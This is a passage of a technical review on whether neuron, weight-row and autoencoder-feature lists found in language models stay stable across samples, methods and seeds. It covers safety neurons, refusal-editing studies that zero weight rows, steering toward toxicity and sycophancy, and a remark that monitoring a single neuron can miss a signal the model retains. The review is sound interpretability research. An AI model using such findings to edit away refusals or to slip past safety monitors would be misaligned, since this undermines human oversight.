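For Llama 3, Li and colleagues added the datasets one at a time and recomputed the overlap left after the removal. The overlap fell by 3.3% when the last dataset added was from the common source, and by 23.7% when it was the one from the other source. The final overlap is 0.19 in both orders, so the overlap among the nine lists from the common source must be about 0.25. Those nine datasets have nearly identical content, so sampling noise explains most of the gap between 0.19 and 1, and the change of source explains a smaller part.

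Noise alone is unlikely to explain that smaller part, though. Each of the nine pairs that include the outside dataset has a similarity at least 0.10 lower than any of the 36 pairs within the common source.

A baseline of this kind should also use the same number of examples. In *RACE*, the overlap with the full-data list was 0.82 for 100 coding problems but only 0.58 for 10, so small datasets can look different because of their size alone. Cavus and colleagues had a baseline for hallucination neurons, but their lists of ten or fewer neurons were too unstable to give a firm answer.

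It is less clear that the outside dataset reveals different safety neurons. SafeNeuron keeps only neurons that pass on every query, so a more varied dataset gives a shorter list, and a difference in length alone lowers the Jaccard similarity. The outside queries may also differ in style. Comparing the list lengths would be an easy first check.

Li and colleagues also built twelve datasets, each covering a single type of harm, such as drugs or privacy violations. Pairs of datasets with more similar content gave only slightly more similar SafeNeuron lists (correlations of 0.12 to 0.28). They suggest that SafeNeuron may depend more on patterns internal to the model than on the meaning of the queries. Noise could also explain the result, because lists that vary a lot between samples of similar text would correlate only weakly with content.

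Across ten datasets, the two weight-level scores gave overlaps of 0.28 to 0.46 for SNIP, which estimates how much the loss would change without a weight, and 0.55 to 0.72 for Wanda. Much of this difference is probably because Wanda's scores depend partly on the size of the weights, which does not change with the dataset. Overlaps for the LoRA method ranged from 0.01 to 0.45. For the layer-level method, the team could not reproduce the refusal counts used to locate safety layers.

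Li and colleagues conclude that current techniques do not find a stable safety region. They say this shows that the methods are inconsistent, not that they have no practical effect, and the numbers support that narrower claim.

### Rankings that predict well and rankings that change the output

If two selection rules disagree on the same data, researchers often judge them by training a probe on each list and comparing the accuracies. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, showed that this can mislead. They used the hidden states of multilingual BERT and of XLM-R, a similar model, and treated each of a layer's 768 coordinates as a neuron. Across 156 combinations of language, layer and grammatical attribute, they ranked the neurons in three ways:

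- by the size of their weights in a linear probe
- by a greedy search with a Gaussian classifier, which assumes normally distributed activations and adds whichever neuron helps most at each step
- by mean difference, a ranking they call Probeless

The three lists of 100 top neurons always had more neurons in common than the 1.7 expected by chance. The linear and mean-difference lists usually overlapped most.

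Antverg and Belinkov tested every ranking with both classifiers. For some attributes, the Gaussian classifier did better with a random or even a reversed ranking than the linear classifier did with its own ranking in the right order. For others, the linear classifier had the same advantage over the Gaussian one. Accuracy can therefore depend more on the classifier than on the neurons. The Gaussian classifier was also better at memorizing arbitrary labels assigned to words, which can raise its accuracy without giving evidence of which neurons hold the attribute.

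An experiment tested which neurons the model uses by moving the activation of each top-ranked neuron from its average for one value of the attribute towards its average for another. For Spanish number in layer 12, the model then predicted the same word with a different value (as in "slept" for "sleeps" when the attribute is tense) in up to 40% of predictions with 80 neurons from the mean-difference ranking, 23% with 150 from the linear ranking and 16% with 140 from the Gaussian ranking. For English tense in the same layer, the linear ranking did slightly better than the mean-difference ranking, with 51% against 46%, but needed 60 neurons instead of 30. In XLM-R, the two rankings were about equal.

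Antverg and Belinkov conclude that mean difference tends to be better than the probes at selecting neurons that the model uses. But their test favors mean difference, because it shifts each neuron in proportion to the difference between its two class averages, and mean difference ranks the neurons with the largest differences first. For a given number of neurons, this ranking therefore tends to change the hidden state the most. The linear ranking may also benefit, since it overlaps most with mean difference. A fair comparison would make the total change equally large for every ranking.

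Their ablation results are better evidence that a model can hold information in neurons it doesn't need. In most cases, zeroing about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2 did not affect the output, and the choice of ranking made little difference. For Spanish gender, zeroing the top 50 mean-difference neurons in that layer changed only 1% of predictions. A possible reason is that other neurons carry the same information.

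Mean difference was also the most consistent ranking across languages. Its top 100 neurons for grammatical number in Spanish and in French had 70 in common, compared with 13 expected by chance. Multilingual BERT may well represent number similarly in both languages. However, ranking by raw mean difference also favors neurons whose activations vary widely, whatever the attribute. This could help explain why, in XLM-R, the overlap was at or above chance for every pair of languages and attributes.

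### Scoring selectors by their agreement

Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, proposed judging selection methods by consensus, since nobody knows which neurons are correct for a concept. They argued that neurons found by several methods are more likely to be informative. They compared six methods on BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-R, using each to pick the top 10, 30 and 50 of a layer's 768 hidden-state coordinates for concepts such as parts of speech. One of these, the threshold method, turns each neuron into an on/off signal and measures how well it matches the concept.

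| Method | Mean Jaccard similarity with the others (BERT) |
|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.269 |
| Elastic net | 0.258 |
| L1 probe | 0.240 |
| L2 probe | 0.177 |
| Threshold method | 0.156 |
| Gaussian classifier | 0.086 |
| Random choice | 0.021 |

Only the closest pairs of methods share more than 60% of their top neurons, the overlap Fan and colleagues emphasize for the best methods. Mean difference and the elastic net shared up to 66% (a Jaccard similarity of about 0.49), and the elastic net and the L1 probe shared up to 64%. The L2 probe shared at most 29% with any other method.

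The three leading methods are mathematically similar, since the elastic net lies between the L1 probe and a mean-difference ranking, but Fan and colleagues regard them as diverse and take their agreement as a sign of quality. They also gave the L1 probe and the elastic net the same L1 penalty, so two of the six voting methods are almost the same method and raise each other's scores. They do warn that, in general, similar methods can form a "lobby" that skews the consensus.

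All six methods use the same labels and activations, so a confound in the data could lead even unrelated methods to select the same neurons. If the nouns in the data are rarer than the other words, for example, every method may select neurons that respond to rare words. Agreement between methods makes it less likely that a neuron is an artifact of one selection rule, but it cannot rule out an artifact of the data.

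The comparison also lacks a baseline for how well each method agrees with itself on fresh examples, and some concepts may have only a few hundred examples. Blicharz and Grunwald's repeated L1 runs on BERT provide such a baseline, though their samples overlap. In those runs, changing the selection rule affected the selected neurons more than changing the sample did.

One pattern does fit the theory of correlated activations. In all three models, the L1 and elastic net probes agreed less with the consensus in the last layer than in the middle layers. In RoBERTa and XLM-R, the L2 probe agreed with the consensus more than either of them in the last layer. Fan and colleagues suspect that the last layers contain many highly correlated neurons, which an L2 probe handles by spreading weight across them.

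The methods in these two studies are still in use, but the models are small by current standards, and neither study had an independent check on which neurons matter. Eswar and colleagues provide one in their 2026 audit of rules for ranking the rows of weight matrices. In the attention layers of Llama-3.1-8B, three rankings that do not trace the model's output (weight size, average activation and Wanda) had a mean pairwise Jaccard similarity of 0.72. For two methods that do trace the output and a combination of the two, the similarity was 0.63 to 0.68. The first group agreed slightly more even though it includes average activation and Wanda, the two rules that had marked rows the model needed as unimportant. Eswar and colleagues attribute the group's agreement to an obvious statistic of the attention weights. In the feed-forward layers, the group's similarity fell to 0.44.

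Agreement was more useful between methods that already worked reasonably well. Combining the integrated-gradients and relevance-propagation rankings gave a perplexity of 66 in the same zeroing test, compared with 98 and 830 for the two methods separately. Shuffling the integrated-gradients ranking before combining gave 119, so the improvement depended partly on real agreement. But a variant built from the rows that only relevance propagation picked did better still, with a perplexity of 28. Rows on which two good methods disagree can therefore be as informative as rows on which they agree.

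### Comparing selectors by accuracy alone

In the standard reference for sparse probing, Gurnee and colleagues (2023) compared five selectors only on accuracy. They did not repeat the selection with other seeds or on subsets of the data, or report how many neurons the selectors had in common. The study therefore provides no evidence about whether the lists are stable.

The design would also have made any overlap hard to interpret. To save computing time, Gurnee and colleagues gave the selectors only the 1,024 neurons in each layer with the largest mean difference. This kept half the neurons per layer in their smallest model and about 6% in their largest. They gave the exact solver only 50, so its solutions are at best optimal among those 50, and a one-minute time limit often stopped it before it could prove optimality. All five selectors therefore favor neurons with large mean differences.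 A neuron that is weak alone but useful in combination may never reach the L1 probe, and Blicharz and Grunwald found that the L1 list for GPT-2 text consisted mostly of such neurons.

Mean difference and the F-statistic, which compares the variation between classes with the variation within them, had almost identical F1 scores at every list length from one to eight, so they probably selected nearly the same neurons. Ranking by L1 weight had a lower F1 score than mean difference with one neuron (0.818 against 0.832) and a higher one with eight (0.906 against 0.890), so it must have selected different neurons at least some of the time.

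Another of their experiments suggests that lists would become unstable once they extend past the few strongest neurons. For compound words in the early layers of Pythia-1B, one to five neurons usually stood out, but the top 50 all had high F1 scores. A list of three might well stay the same in a new sample, but a list of 20 would have to draw on many nearly equal candidates, and small differences between samples would decide which ones it contained.

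Gurnee and colleagues are cautious about the neurons that seemed to respond to one concept. When they probed for types of athlete, they found neurons that responded to a sport in general, and the neuron for ice hockey players seemed to respond to Canadian topics. For context neurons such as the French one, they write that "conclusive statements about monosemanticity remain methodologically out of reach" (a monosemantic neuron responds to exactly one feature). Proving monosemanticity would require a precise definition of "French" and a search through billions of words for rare exceptions.

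Switching off a context neuron also had less effect in larger models, raising loss on French text by 8% in the smallest model but by only 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. A larger network may spread the concept over more neurons, or have other neurons that can compensate. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that a probe that uses as few neurons as possible can miss important ones that are redundant within the probing dataset.

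### Neurons that recur in retrained models

Better evidence for dedicated units comes from *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024), which uses no labels or probes. It tests whether networks that start from different random weights develop the same individual neurons. The study compares five versions of GPT2-small and five of GPT2-medium. The models in each group share an architecture and training data, which makes matches as easy as possible to find.

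They correlated the activations of each feed-forward neuron in one model with those of every neuron in each of the other four models, over 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words), and kept the highest correlation per model. With tens of thousands of candidates, some correlations will be high by chance, so they repeated the search with each layer's neurons replaced by random mixtures of them and subtracted the highest correlation found this way. A neuron's excess correlation is the average difference over the four models, and they call the neuron universal if its excess correlation exceeds 0.5.

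By this standard, 1.23% of neurons in GPT2-medium are universal, compared with 4.16% in GPT2-small and 1.26% in Pythia-160M. Gurnee and colleagues say there is no principled threshold, so these shares depend on the choice of 0.5. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that the correlation with the random mixtures may grow faster with model size than the correlation with actual neurons. In that case, the share in GPT2-medium could be lower only because the score subtracts a larger correlation with the mixtures.

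The result is good evidence that some dedicated units exist. If a network stored every concept in an arbitrary combination of neurons, individual neurons would match across retrained models no better than random mixtures of neurons do. The universal neurons are also usually inactive and occasionally very active, as one would expect of dedicated units, whereas other neurons typically have a roughly bell-shaped distribution of inputs to the activation function. Many universal neurons had a clear role, such as responding when the previous token contained a comma, or in medical text. Recurrence alone would be weaker evidence, since a neuron that responds to two unrelated things could also recur.

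*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five models through training and found that more than 80% of universal neurons remained universal at later checkpoints. Switching them off significantly raised the models' loss.

However, the finding is weak evidence about a given probe's list. Sixty neurons drawn at random from GPT2-medium would include fewer than one universal neuron on average, but a probe may well select universal neurons more often than chance, because a neuron that is active only for one kind of text is a good predictor. Gurnee and colleagues did not test this, which would require a published list from a model with several independently trained versions.

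A selected neuron can also be stable across resamples but not across retrained models, or the reverse. A neuron may be specific to one trained network and still be the best predictor of a label there, so the probe would select it in every resample. Conversely, a universal neuron may have a near-copy in the same network, and an L1 probe could then select either one depending on the sample. The study also covers only feed-forward neurons in small models, so it provides no evidence about lists of hidden-state coordinates such as Blicharz and Grunwald's.

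## Whether different lists do the same job

An unstable neuron list matters little if every version predicts the label, or changes the model's behavior, equally well. Breast cancer researchers faced the same question in the 2000s. Several teams had published gene signatures, lists of genes whose activity in a tumor helps predict how the patient will fare. Like neuron lists, the signatures were selected from thousands of correlated candidates using a limited sample, and they had few genes in common.

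### Gene signatures that agree on patients but not on genes

Kim (2009), in *Effects of sample size on robustness and prediction accuracy*, pooled eight breast cancer datasets from one measuring platform, 1,372 samples in total, and built gene signatures from subsets of different sizes. The overlap between independently built signatures rose linearly with the number of samples and averaged 16.56% at 600. If that trend continued, 50% overlap would require about 1,800 samples. The signatures agreed much more in their predictions than in their genes. With only 300 samples, different signatures predicted the same outcome for up to 94.61% of patients.

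Matching predictions are stronger evidence than equal accuracy that two signatures do the same job. Two signatures that are each right about 70% of patients could agree on as few as 40% of them, if they never err on the same patient. *A comprehensive analysis of prognostic signatures* found that nine signatures classified patients about equally well on one dataset, which is therefore weaker evidence than Kim's result. However, some agreement is expected by chance. Two unrelated signatures that each put 90% of patients in the same risk group would match on 82% of them.

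*Meta-analysis of gene expression profiles in breast cancer* describes an earlier comparison on 295 patients, in which four signatures and a grouping of tumors into subtypes gave concordant risk classes. The meta-analysis itself covers 2,833 tumors and uses modules, sets of genes whose activity rises and falls together, to look for what the signatures have in common. Two signatures can list different genes from the same module and carry the same information, just as an L1 probe can replace one neuron with another whose activations are nearly the same.

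Different gene expression signatures do not always give the same result for the same patient. Laas, Mallon and colleagues (2016), in *Low Concordance between Gene Expression Signatures*, compared eight signatures on six datasets of one tumor type and found agreement low enough that it could impair clinical use. Those signatures already existed and had different origins, whereas Kim drew every signature from one pool. Neuron lists from different research groups are more like the eight that Laas, Mallon and colleagues compared.

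Good accuracy can be partly luck. *Do Two Machine-Learning Based Prognostic Signatures for Breast Cancer Capture the Same* recounts a criticism that many teams had derived and tested their signature on a single, arbitrary split of the samples. When critics repeated the analysis with other splits, they found that many of the published success rates were overoptimistic. So the claim that predictions stay accurate even when the list varies also needs to be tested by resampling.

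### Copying and removing the selected neurons

To test what their selected BERT neurons do, Blicharz and Grunwald trained an L2 probe on all 9,216 neurons alongside each L1 probe, then held the L2 probe fixed and edited its inputs in two ways. In the copying test (activation patching), they replaced the selected neurons' activations on a human-written text with those from an AI-written text of the same genre and checked whether the L2 probe now labelled the text as AI-written. In the removal test (mean ablation), they replaced the selected activations with their average over the training texts and measured the loss of accuracy. The last two columns of the table compare the L2 probe with a new probe that uses only the stable neurons, those in at least 12 of the 15 lists.

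| Text by | Answers flipped by copying selected neurons | Flipped by copying random neurons | Accuracy lost by removing selected neurons (points) | Accuracy, all neurons | Accuracy, stable neurons only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.23% | 0.08% | 0.03 | 98.8% | 97.2% |
| GPT-2 | 3.13% | 0.32% | 0.11 | 95.9% | 91.3% |
| MPT | 1.52% | 0.14% | 0.05 | 97.2% | 94.4% |
| Mistral | 1.73% | 0.12% | 0.10 | 97.1% | 93.4% |
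| LLaMA | 1.07% | 0.11% | 0.11 | 98.6% | 96.0% |
| Cohere | 8.15% | 0.79% | 1.06 | 90.5% | 86.5% |

Copying the selected neurons' activations from AI-written to human-written texts flipped the answer 10 to 16 times as often as copying those of equally many random neurons. In the opposite direction, the factor was 7 to 12. Changing 62 activations raised the predicted probability that one human-written news article was AI-written from 0.7% to 65.4%. But copying the selected neurons' activations still left 92% to 99% of answers unchanged, and removing those neurons barely hurt performance except for Cohere.

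Blicharz and Grunwald conclude that the selected neurons are sufficient to drive the probe's answer but mostly not necessary. For example, suppose ten neurons all equal +1 on AI-written text and −1 on human text, and a probe averages them. A new probe trained on any one of them would be perfect, so each neuron is sufficient for detection. Setting one neuron to its average of 0 only shrinks the score from 1 to 0.9, so no single neuron is necessary. Ten teams could each publish a different one-neuron list that detects AI-written text, but each would be wrong to conclude that the signal is only in its neuron.

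The example also shows that a list of neurons can be sufficient to train a new probe but not to change the old probe's answer. Copying one of the ten neurons from an AI-written text into a human text only moves the human text's score from −1 to −0.8, and it takes six copied neurons to change the answer. The low flip rates suggest that this is usually the case in BERT.

Because the L2 probe is linear, both tests measure nearly the same quantity. Copying a set S of neurons changes the score of a text by

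Σⱼ∈S wⱼ(donorⱼ − targetⱼ)

where wⱼ is the probe's weight on neuron j. For an average pair of texts, this is the part of the gap between the two classes that runs through S. With balanced classes, the training average lies halfway between the class averages, so removal moves a typical text only half as far. Removal also counts only the net change in accuracy, so mistakes it corrects offset mistakes it causes. A set can easily pass the copying test and look irrelevant in the removal test.

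As with the hallucination neurons, a comparison with random neurons is too weak to support a localization claim. The comparison would need control neurons that are informative themselves, such as the 784 that individually separate MPT's text from human writing.

Blicharz and Grunwald did remove those 784 neurons. They describe the test as keeping only the chosen neurons, but its figures for the L1 lists are identical to those for removing them, so it must have been a removal test. For MPT, accuracy fell by 6.9 points after removing the longer list and by 0.05 after removing the L1 list. They count the small loss in the L1 list's favour, but if the neurons were removed, it means that the probe barely depended on them. Removing 784 informative neurons probably takes out many of the substitutes along with the neurons they could replace.

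The results suggest that the different versions of a list do the same job. The copying test used the separate list from each of the 15 training sets, and the flip rates had standard deviations of 0.2 to 1.3 points, roughly what chance alone would produce with 750 human texts in each test fold. However, this is a mild test because the lists share most of their neurons.

All of these interventions affect only the probe. The team saved BERT's activations once and edited the saved numbers, so changing a coordinate in layer 3 had no effect on layer 4, and BERT produced no output from the edited activations. In this study, "causal" refers to what determines the L2 probe's answer.

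### Accuracy on a few neurons and on unseen generators

The probe that reads only stable neurons was 1.6 to 4.6 percentage points less accurate than the full probe. That is good for 45 to 62 neurons, though for GPT-4 text the error rate more than doubles, from 1.2% to 2.8%. These figures are slightly optimistic, because the 15 training sets used to choose the stable neurons together contain every text, including those later used for testing. A comparison with a random list of the same length would have been useful, since random neurons did fairly well in Gurnee and colleagues' experiments.

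In a harder test, Blicharz and Grunwald grouped all 11 generators in their benchmark into five families, selected neurons using four of them, and tested on the fifth. A probe on the 91 to 125 stable neurons was 76.3% to 93.7% accurate on the unseen family, compared with 88.6% to 99.7% for a probe on all neurons.

The selected neurons reportedly retain 86% to 94% of the full accuracy, but guessing already gives 50% on balanced classes. Counting only accuracy above 50%, they retain 68% to 88%. For the MPT family, the error rate rose from 0.9% to 14.3%. A fixed list is therefore usable on new generators, with some loss of accuracy, even though the lists for individual generators have little in common.

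### Random lists of the same length

In *NeuroActiSep*, Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026) ran the control that had been missing for hallucination. They studied feed-forward neurons in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, at the last token of the prompt, before the answer begins. They ranked neurons by a variant of mean difference that also accounts for how strongly a neuron writes into the hidden state. They chose neurons using 8,000 factual prompts from one dataset, then trained probes on those neurons for two others, TriviaQA and TruthfulQA (whose questions invite common misconceptions).

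With several thousand neurons, selection did not help. On the dataset used to select the neurons, the selected sets had AUROCs of 0.825, 0.738 and 0.753 in the three models, while random sets averaged 0.829, 0.753 and 0.768. The lowest-ranked neurons scored close to 0.5, so the ranking does contain information.

For shorter lists, the team drew 250 random sets at each of seven lengths from 4 to 256, with the same number of neurons per layer as the selected list. This is a stricter control than drawing from the whole network, because the top-ranked neurons are mostly in the upper layers, where the signal is stronger. On TriviaQA, the selected neurons beat the random average at every length, by the widest margin on the shortest lists. On TruthfulQA, they beat it up to 64 neurons for Mistral, up to 128 for Llama, and at no length for Qwen. Vankadaru and colleagues found much the same in medical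 models.

Redundancy explains why the advantage shrinks. Suppose each neuron's average differs between true and false answers by δ standard deviations, and any two neurons have correlation ρ within each class. The average of k such neurons separates the classes by

δ · √(k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ))

standard deviations, which approaches δ/√ρ as k grows. A ranking that scores neurons one at a time finds neurons with a large δ, but they are often similar to each other, which means a large ρ. Take δ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.2 for the selected neurons, and δ = 0.25 and ρ = 0.05 for random ones. If the averages are normally distributed, four neurons give AUROCs of 0.71 and 0.63, while 256 neurons give 0.78 for both. These values are invented for illustration, but the same mechanism would let random sets catch up in a real model.

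Derogar Odolou and colleagues describe their neurons as "efficient coordinates" for a compact predictor, not the only neurons that carry the information. That seems right, so it hardly matters for detection if a third of a 256-neuron list changes in the next run. In a list of four, though, one changed neuron may lower accuracy, so a researcher should check both how much the lists overlap and how accurate each one is. The team did not intervene on the neurons, so their results don't show what causes hallucination.

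### Different rows that produce the same refusals

Eswar and colleagues did test a language model's own output. Besides removing rows that a selector ranked as unimportant, they looked for rows of the weight matrices whose removal makes a model refuse harmful requests. Using 64 pairs of harmful and matched harmless prompts, they scored each row by how much it pushed the model towards opening with a word such as "Sure" rather than one such as "Unfortunately". Rows scored highest if they did this on harmful prompts but not on harmless ones, and the score penalised rows that matter for predicting ordinary text. They then set the top-ranked rows to zero, usually the top 0.5% to 10%.

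Llama-3.1-8B refused 48.8% of the harmful prompts about hate before editing. Edits based on integrated gradients, relevance propagation or their combination raised its refusal rate on harmful prompts about hate and crime to between 82% and 95%, while it refused at most 8% of the matched harmless prompts. These rates are the best among 36 settings, and neighbouring settings were within about 10 to 20 points of them.

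The control zeroed the same number of rows in each layer but chose them at random. For hate, zeroing the rows chosen by relevance propagation gave 81% refusals, compared with 27% for the random rows. For medical topics, the rates were 77% and 0.3%. The effect therefore depends on which rows are zeroed within each layer, not only on which layers they are in.

Yet two lists that share few rows can both make the model refuse. For the top 1% of rows, the lists from integrated gradients and relevance propagation had a Jaccard similarity of only 0.03 to 0.06 in all four models and for every type of harm. Eswar and colleagues interpret this as 3 to 6 shared rows in every 100, but for lists of equal length it corresponds to 6 to 11, so about nine rows in ten still differ. They conclude that refusal lies in a redundant subspace and explicitly do not claim that any one set is necessary.

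The choice of method affected the list more than the type of harm did. In Qwen3-8B, the lists that relevance propagation produced for hate and for crime had a similarity of 0.445, far higher than the similarity between the two methods' lists for hate. A reader who compared lists from only one method would see a consistent set of "refusal rows" and could easily take it for the mechanism.

Whether two lists do the same job depends on which effects are measured, because lists that succeed on the main measure can still differ in side effects. For prompts about adult content in Llama-3.1-8B, some settings of relevance propagation kept refusals of harmless prompts below 10%, but no setting of integrated gradients did. Every successful edit also had unwanted side effects. Refusals of harmless prompts that look dangerous rose from 30% to between 57% and 88%, and the hate and crime edits lowered accuracy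 on school-level math problems by 22 to 34 points.

Average activation, which had given one of the steadiest rankings on ordinary text, performed worst here. Removing the rows it ranked highest lowered the refusal rate on hate prompts from 48.8% to 12.4%. These rows fire strongly on most inputs, and some of them apparently support refusal.

### Stable directions from unstable parts

Researchers can also steer a model by adding a vector to its hidden state while it generates text. *CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) builds such vectors from sparse autoencoder features. The method finds pairs of features in successive layers that fire together and point in similar directions, and keeps the 30 pairs that best distinguish prompts with the target behaviour from contrasting prompts. Each layer's steering vector is the average direction of its features in those pairs.

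They repeated the procedure in Gemma-2-2B on two resamples of the prompts, for toxicity and for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user's stated view. The two sets of edges had a Jaccard similarity of 0.77 for toxicity and 0.58 for sycophancy. The steering vectors were more alike, with average cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97 (1 means the same direction), and their effect on the model's behaviour was almost the same in both runs.

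Averaging can produce this stability, but only under a condition. Suppose each run picks m features of equal length, the two runs share a fraction f of them, and any two different features have cosine similarity c. The cosine similarity between the two averages is then

(f + c(m − f)) / (1 + c(m − 1))

If two lists each contain m = 8 features, about the number per layer in CircuitSteer, and share half of them, their averages have a similarity of 0.89 when the cosine similarity c between different features is 0.3. Two lists with nothing in common still reach 0.77. When c = 0, the similarity equals the shared fraction f, here 0.5, and averaging does not help. Coordinates of a hidden state are perpendicular by definition, so c = 0 for a list of such neurons, and a vector made by averaging them is exactly as unstable as the list.

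The evidence that the vectors are stable is also limited. It rests on a single comparison between two resamples, and another test in the same paper gives less favourable results. That test almost certainly uses the same two runs, since it reports the same average effects for two random resplits, but it compares them with the vector from the original data. The similarity of the edges is 0.43 for toxicity and 0.22 for sycophancy, while the cosine similarity of the vectors is 0.83 and 0.77. The vectors are still much more stable than the edges in both cases, but they are not nearly identical.

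Changing only the contrasting prompts affected the two behaviours very differently. For toxicity, replacing them with unrelated web text gave an edge similarity of 0.07 and a vector similarity of 0.60, and the vector still reduced toxicity by 0.118, compared with 0.167 originally. For sycophancy, even a new sample of contrasting prompts from the same domain cut the vector similarity to 0.45 and the effect from 0.070 to 0.014. Unrelated text eliminated the effect. Saadatinia and colleagues point out that such text lacks the multiple-choice format of the sycophancy prompts, so the method cannot isolate what is specific to sycophancy. Whether steering still works when the list is unstable therefore has to be tested for each behaviour.

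### Dictionaries that change with the training seed

Sparse autoencoders raise a related problem before probing begins, because retraining one with a different seed produces a partly different dictionary of feature directions. Resampling the probe's data does not change the dictionary, so the probe always chooses from the same features.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the initialization between runs. They counted a feature as reappearing in another run if that run had a feature with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. About 52% of the 16,384 features reappeared in nearly every run, and about 10% in almost none.

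Masking the unstable features damaged the reconstruction of the activations much less than masking a quarter as many stable features did. The unstable features also spanned fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and the subspace they spanned was closely matched from one run to another. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this in a toy model with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but an individual feature in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. Many sets of directions describe a plane equally well, and each run learns one of them.

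For GPT-2, much of the agreement between the subspaces from different runs would be expected by chance. The unstable features have an effective rank (a measure of how many dimensions they really use) of about 60% of the full space, and two random subspaces of that size would capture about 60% of each other's variance.

Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the share of stable features depends heavily on the settings. In a 70-million-parameter model, 64% of features recurred across three seeds when 64 could be active at once, 56% at 128 and 3% at 256, where most features had almost stopped firing. They cite an earlier result of 30% shared features between two runs on Llama 3 8B. They also found that features with many close neighbours in the dictionary recur more often than isolated ones. They had expected the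 opposite, because a crowded region should leave more freedom to choose directions, as in the plane of the toy model. Gerasimov and colleagues' account may therefore explain only some of the instability.

A published list of autoencoder features can be unstable because the probe may select other features from the same dictionary, or because another dictionary may not contain those features at all.

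### Which uses survive an unstable list

Detection is the use least affected by unstable lists, because someone who wants to flag AI-written text or likely hallucinations can freeze one list and check its accuracy on fresh data. Blicharz and Grunwald report the accuracy of their probes but not how often probes with different lists agree on the same text. Kim measured that kind of agreement for cancer patients, and the same check would be useful here. If the result has consequences for a writer, it should not depend on which of several equally accurate lists the developer used.

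Steering, and edits that add a behaviour, can also work when the selected neurons differ, because researchers can measure the effect of the finished vector or edited model directly. They need to measure side effects as well and repeat the test with new contrasting data. Edits meant to remove a behaviour are less reliable, because if other neurons carry the same signal, deleting the neurons on one list may leave the behaviour intact. That would fit the small effects of suppressing hallucination neurons.

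If two methods return lists of "refusal rows" that share only a tenth of their entries, and both lists produce refusals, neither list can be the one place where the model represents refusal. At most, each is one of many lists that work.

Monitoring or editing a single neuron is riskier still. In the example with ten identical neurons, one could stop responding after further training while the other nine kept responding. A monitor that tracked only that neuron would miss the signal, although the model still had it.

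## Stability selection and bootstrap inclusion frequencies

Some uses of a neuron list, such as editing and monitoring, depend on the particular neurons in it, so researchers need to know which of them would be selected again on another sample. Repeating the selection on many random subsamples of the data helps to answer this by giving each neuron an inclusion frequency, the share of runs that selected it. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2009), in *Stability Selection*, built these frequencies into a procedure that also limits the expected number of false selections.

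### The procedure and its bound

With an L1 probe, the procedure has four steps:

1. Draw half of the examples at random, without replacement.
2. Fit the probe at each of a range of penalties, and record which neurons get non-zero weights.
3. Repeat this about 100 times and compute, for every neuron and penalty, the share of half-samples in which the probe selected the neuron.
4. Keep every neuron whose highest frequency across the penalties reaches a threshold π, usually between 0.6 and 0.9.

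Let p be the number of candidate neurons, V the number of false selections on the final list, and q the average number of neurons that the probe selects on a half-sample at one or more of the penalties. Then

E(V) ≤ q² / ((2π − 1)p)

In Blicharz and Grunwald's BERT experiment, p is 9,216 and a typical list has about 75 neurons. With π = 0.8, the bound is 5,625/5,530, or about 1.0, so on average at most about one neuron on the final list would be false.

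The proof starts with a neuron unrelated to the label. The probe selects it on a half-sample with probability at most q/p, here 0.8%. Selections on two disjoint halves of the data are independent, so the probe selects the neuron in both halves with probability at most (q/p)², or about 1 in 15,000.

A neuron with a high inclusion frequency must be selected in both halves of many splits. If a neuron is missing from 20% of the half-samples, at most 40% of splits have a half that misses it, so both halves select it in at least 60% of splits. In general, for an inclusion frequency of π, this share is at least 2π − 1. For an irrelevant neuron, the expected share is only 1 in 15,000, so by Markov's inequality the share reaches 60% with a probability of at most (q/p)²/(2π − 1), about 1 in 9,000. Summing over at most 9,216 irrelevant neurons gives an upper bound of about 1.0 on the expected number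 with an inclusion frequency of at least 80%.

The strength of the penalty depends on both C and the sample size, so the same C gives shorter lists on half the data. Matching the penalty that Blicharz and Grunwald used on 7,500 texts at C = 0.005 would require C = 0.01 on half-samples of 3,750.

### What the bound requires of activations

The bound rests on three assumptions:

- The examples are independent.
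- The selector does at least as well as random guessing.
- The selection of noise variables is exchangeable, which in practice means that each has the same chance of being selected.

Random guessing is an easy standard to beat, but activations can violate the other two assumptions.

Examples that come from the same text are not independent. For instance, the original hallucination study took two sets of scores from each response. If one set goes into each half, the halves are not independent samples, so the researcher should split the data by response.

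Exchangeability is a bigger problem. Hofner, Boccuto and Göker (2014), in *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations*, explain that it requires, for example, all noise variables to have the same correlation with the signal variables. Neurons don't meet this condition, since some are near-copies of a relevant neuron and others are nearly unrelated to it. If every irrelevant neuron the probe selects comes from a pool of 1,000 candidates, the effective p is 1,000 and the bound rises from 1.0 to 9.4. Adding 100,000 neurons that never fire would lower the stated bound to 0.09 without changing any list. A very small bound for a large network may therefore reflect only how many neurons the network has.

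Meinshausen and Bühlmann admit that the assumption is stronger than one would wish, so they tested the bound on two biological datasets, with 660 and 4,088 variables, that probably violate the assumption. Because they generated the response from a few of the variables, they knew which selections were correct, and they found that the number of false selections was well controlled. This is encouraging, but it covers only cases where a sparse linear model is true.

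In that kind of model, a selection is "false" if the variable's true weight is zero. If exact sparsity fails for neurons, as seems likely, almost no selection counts as false. Selecting a neuron that tracks a confound does not count as false either. If hallucinated answers tend to be longer than correct ones, a neuron that responds to length is a real predictor of the label, and the probe may select it in every half-sample.

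If a neuron passes the threshold, the selector therefore reliably picks it on data from this source. As with any stable list, other neurons may carry the same signal, and the selected neuron may also respond to other concepts.

### Why 80% of cross-validation runs is a different test

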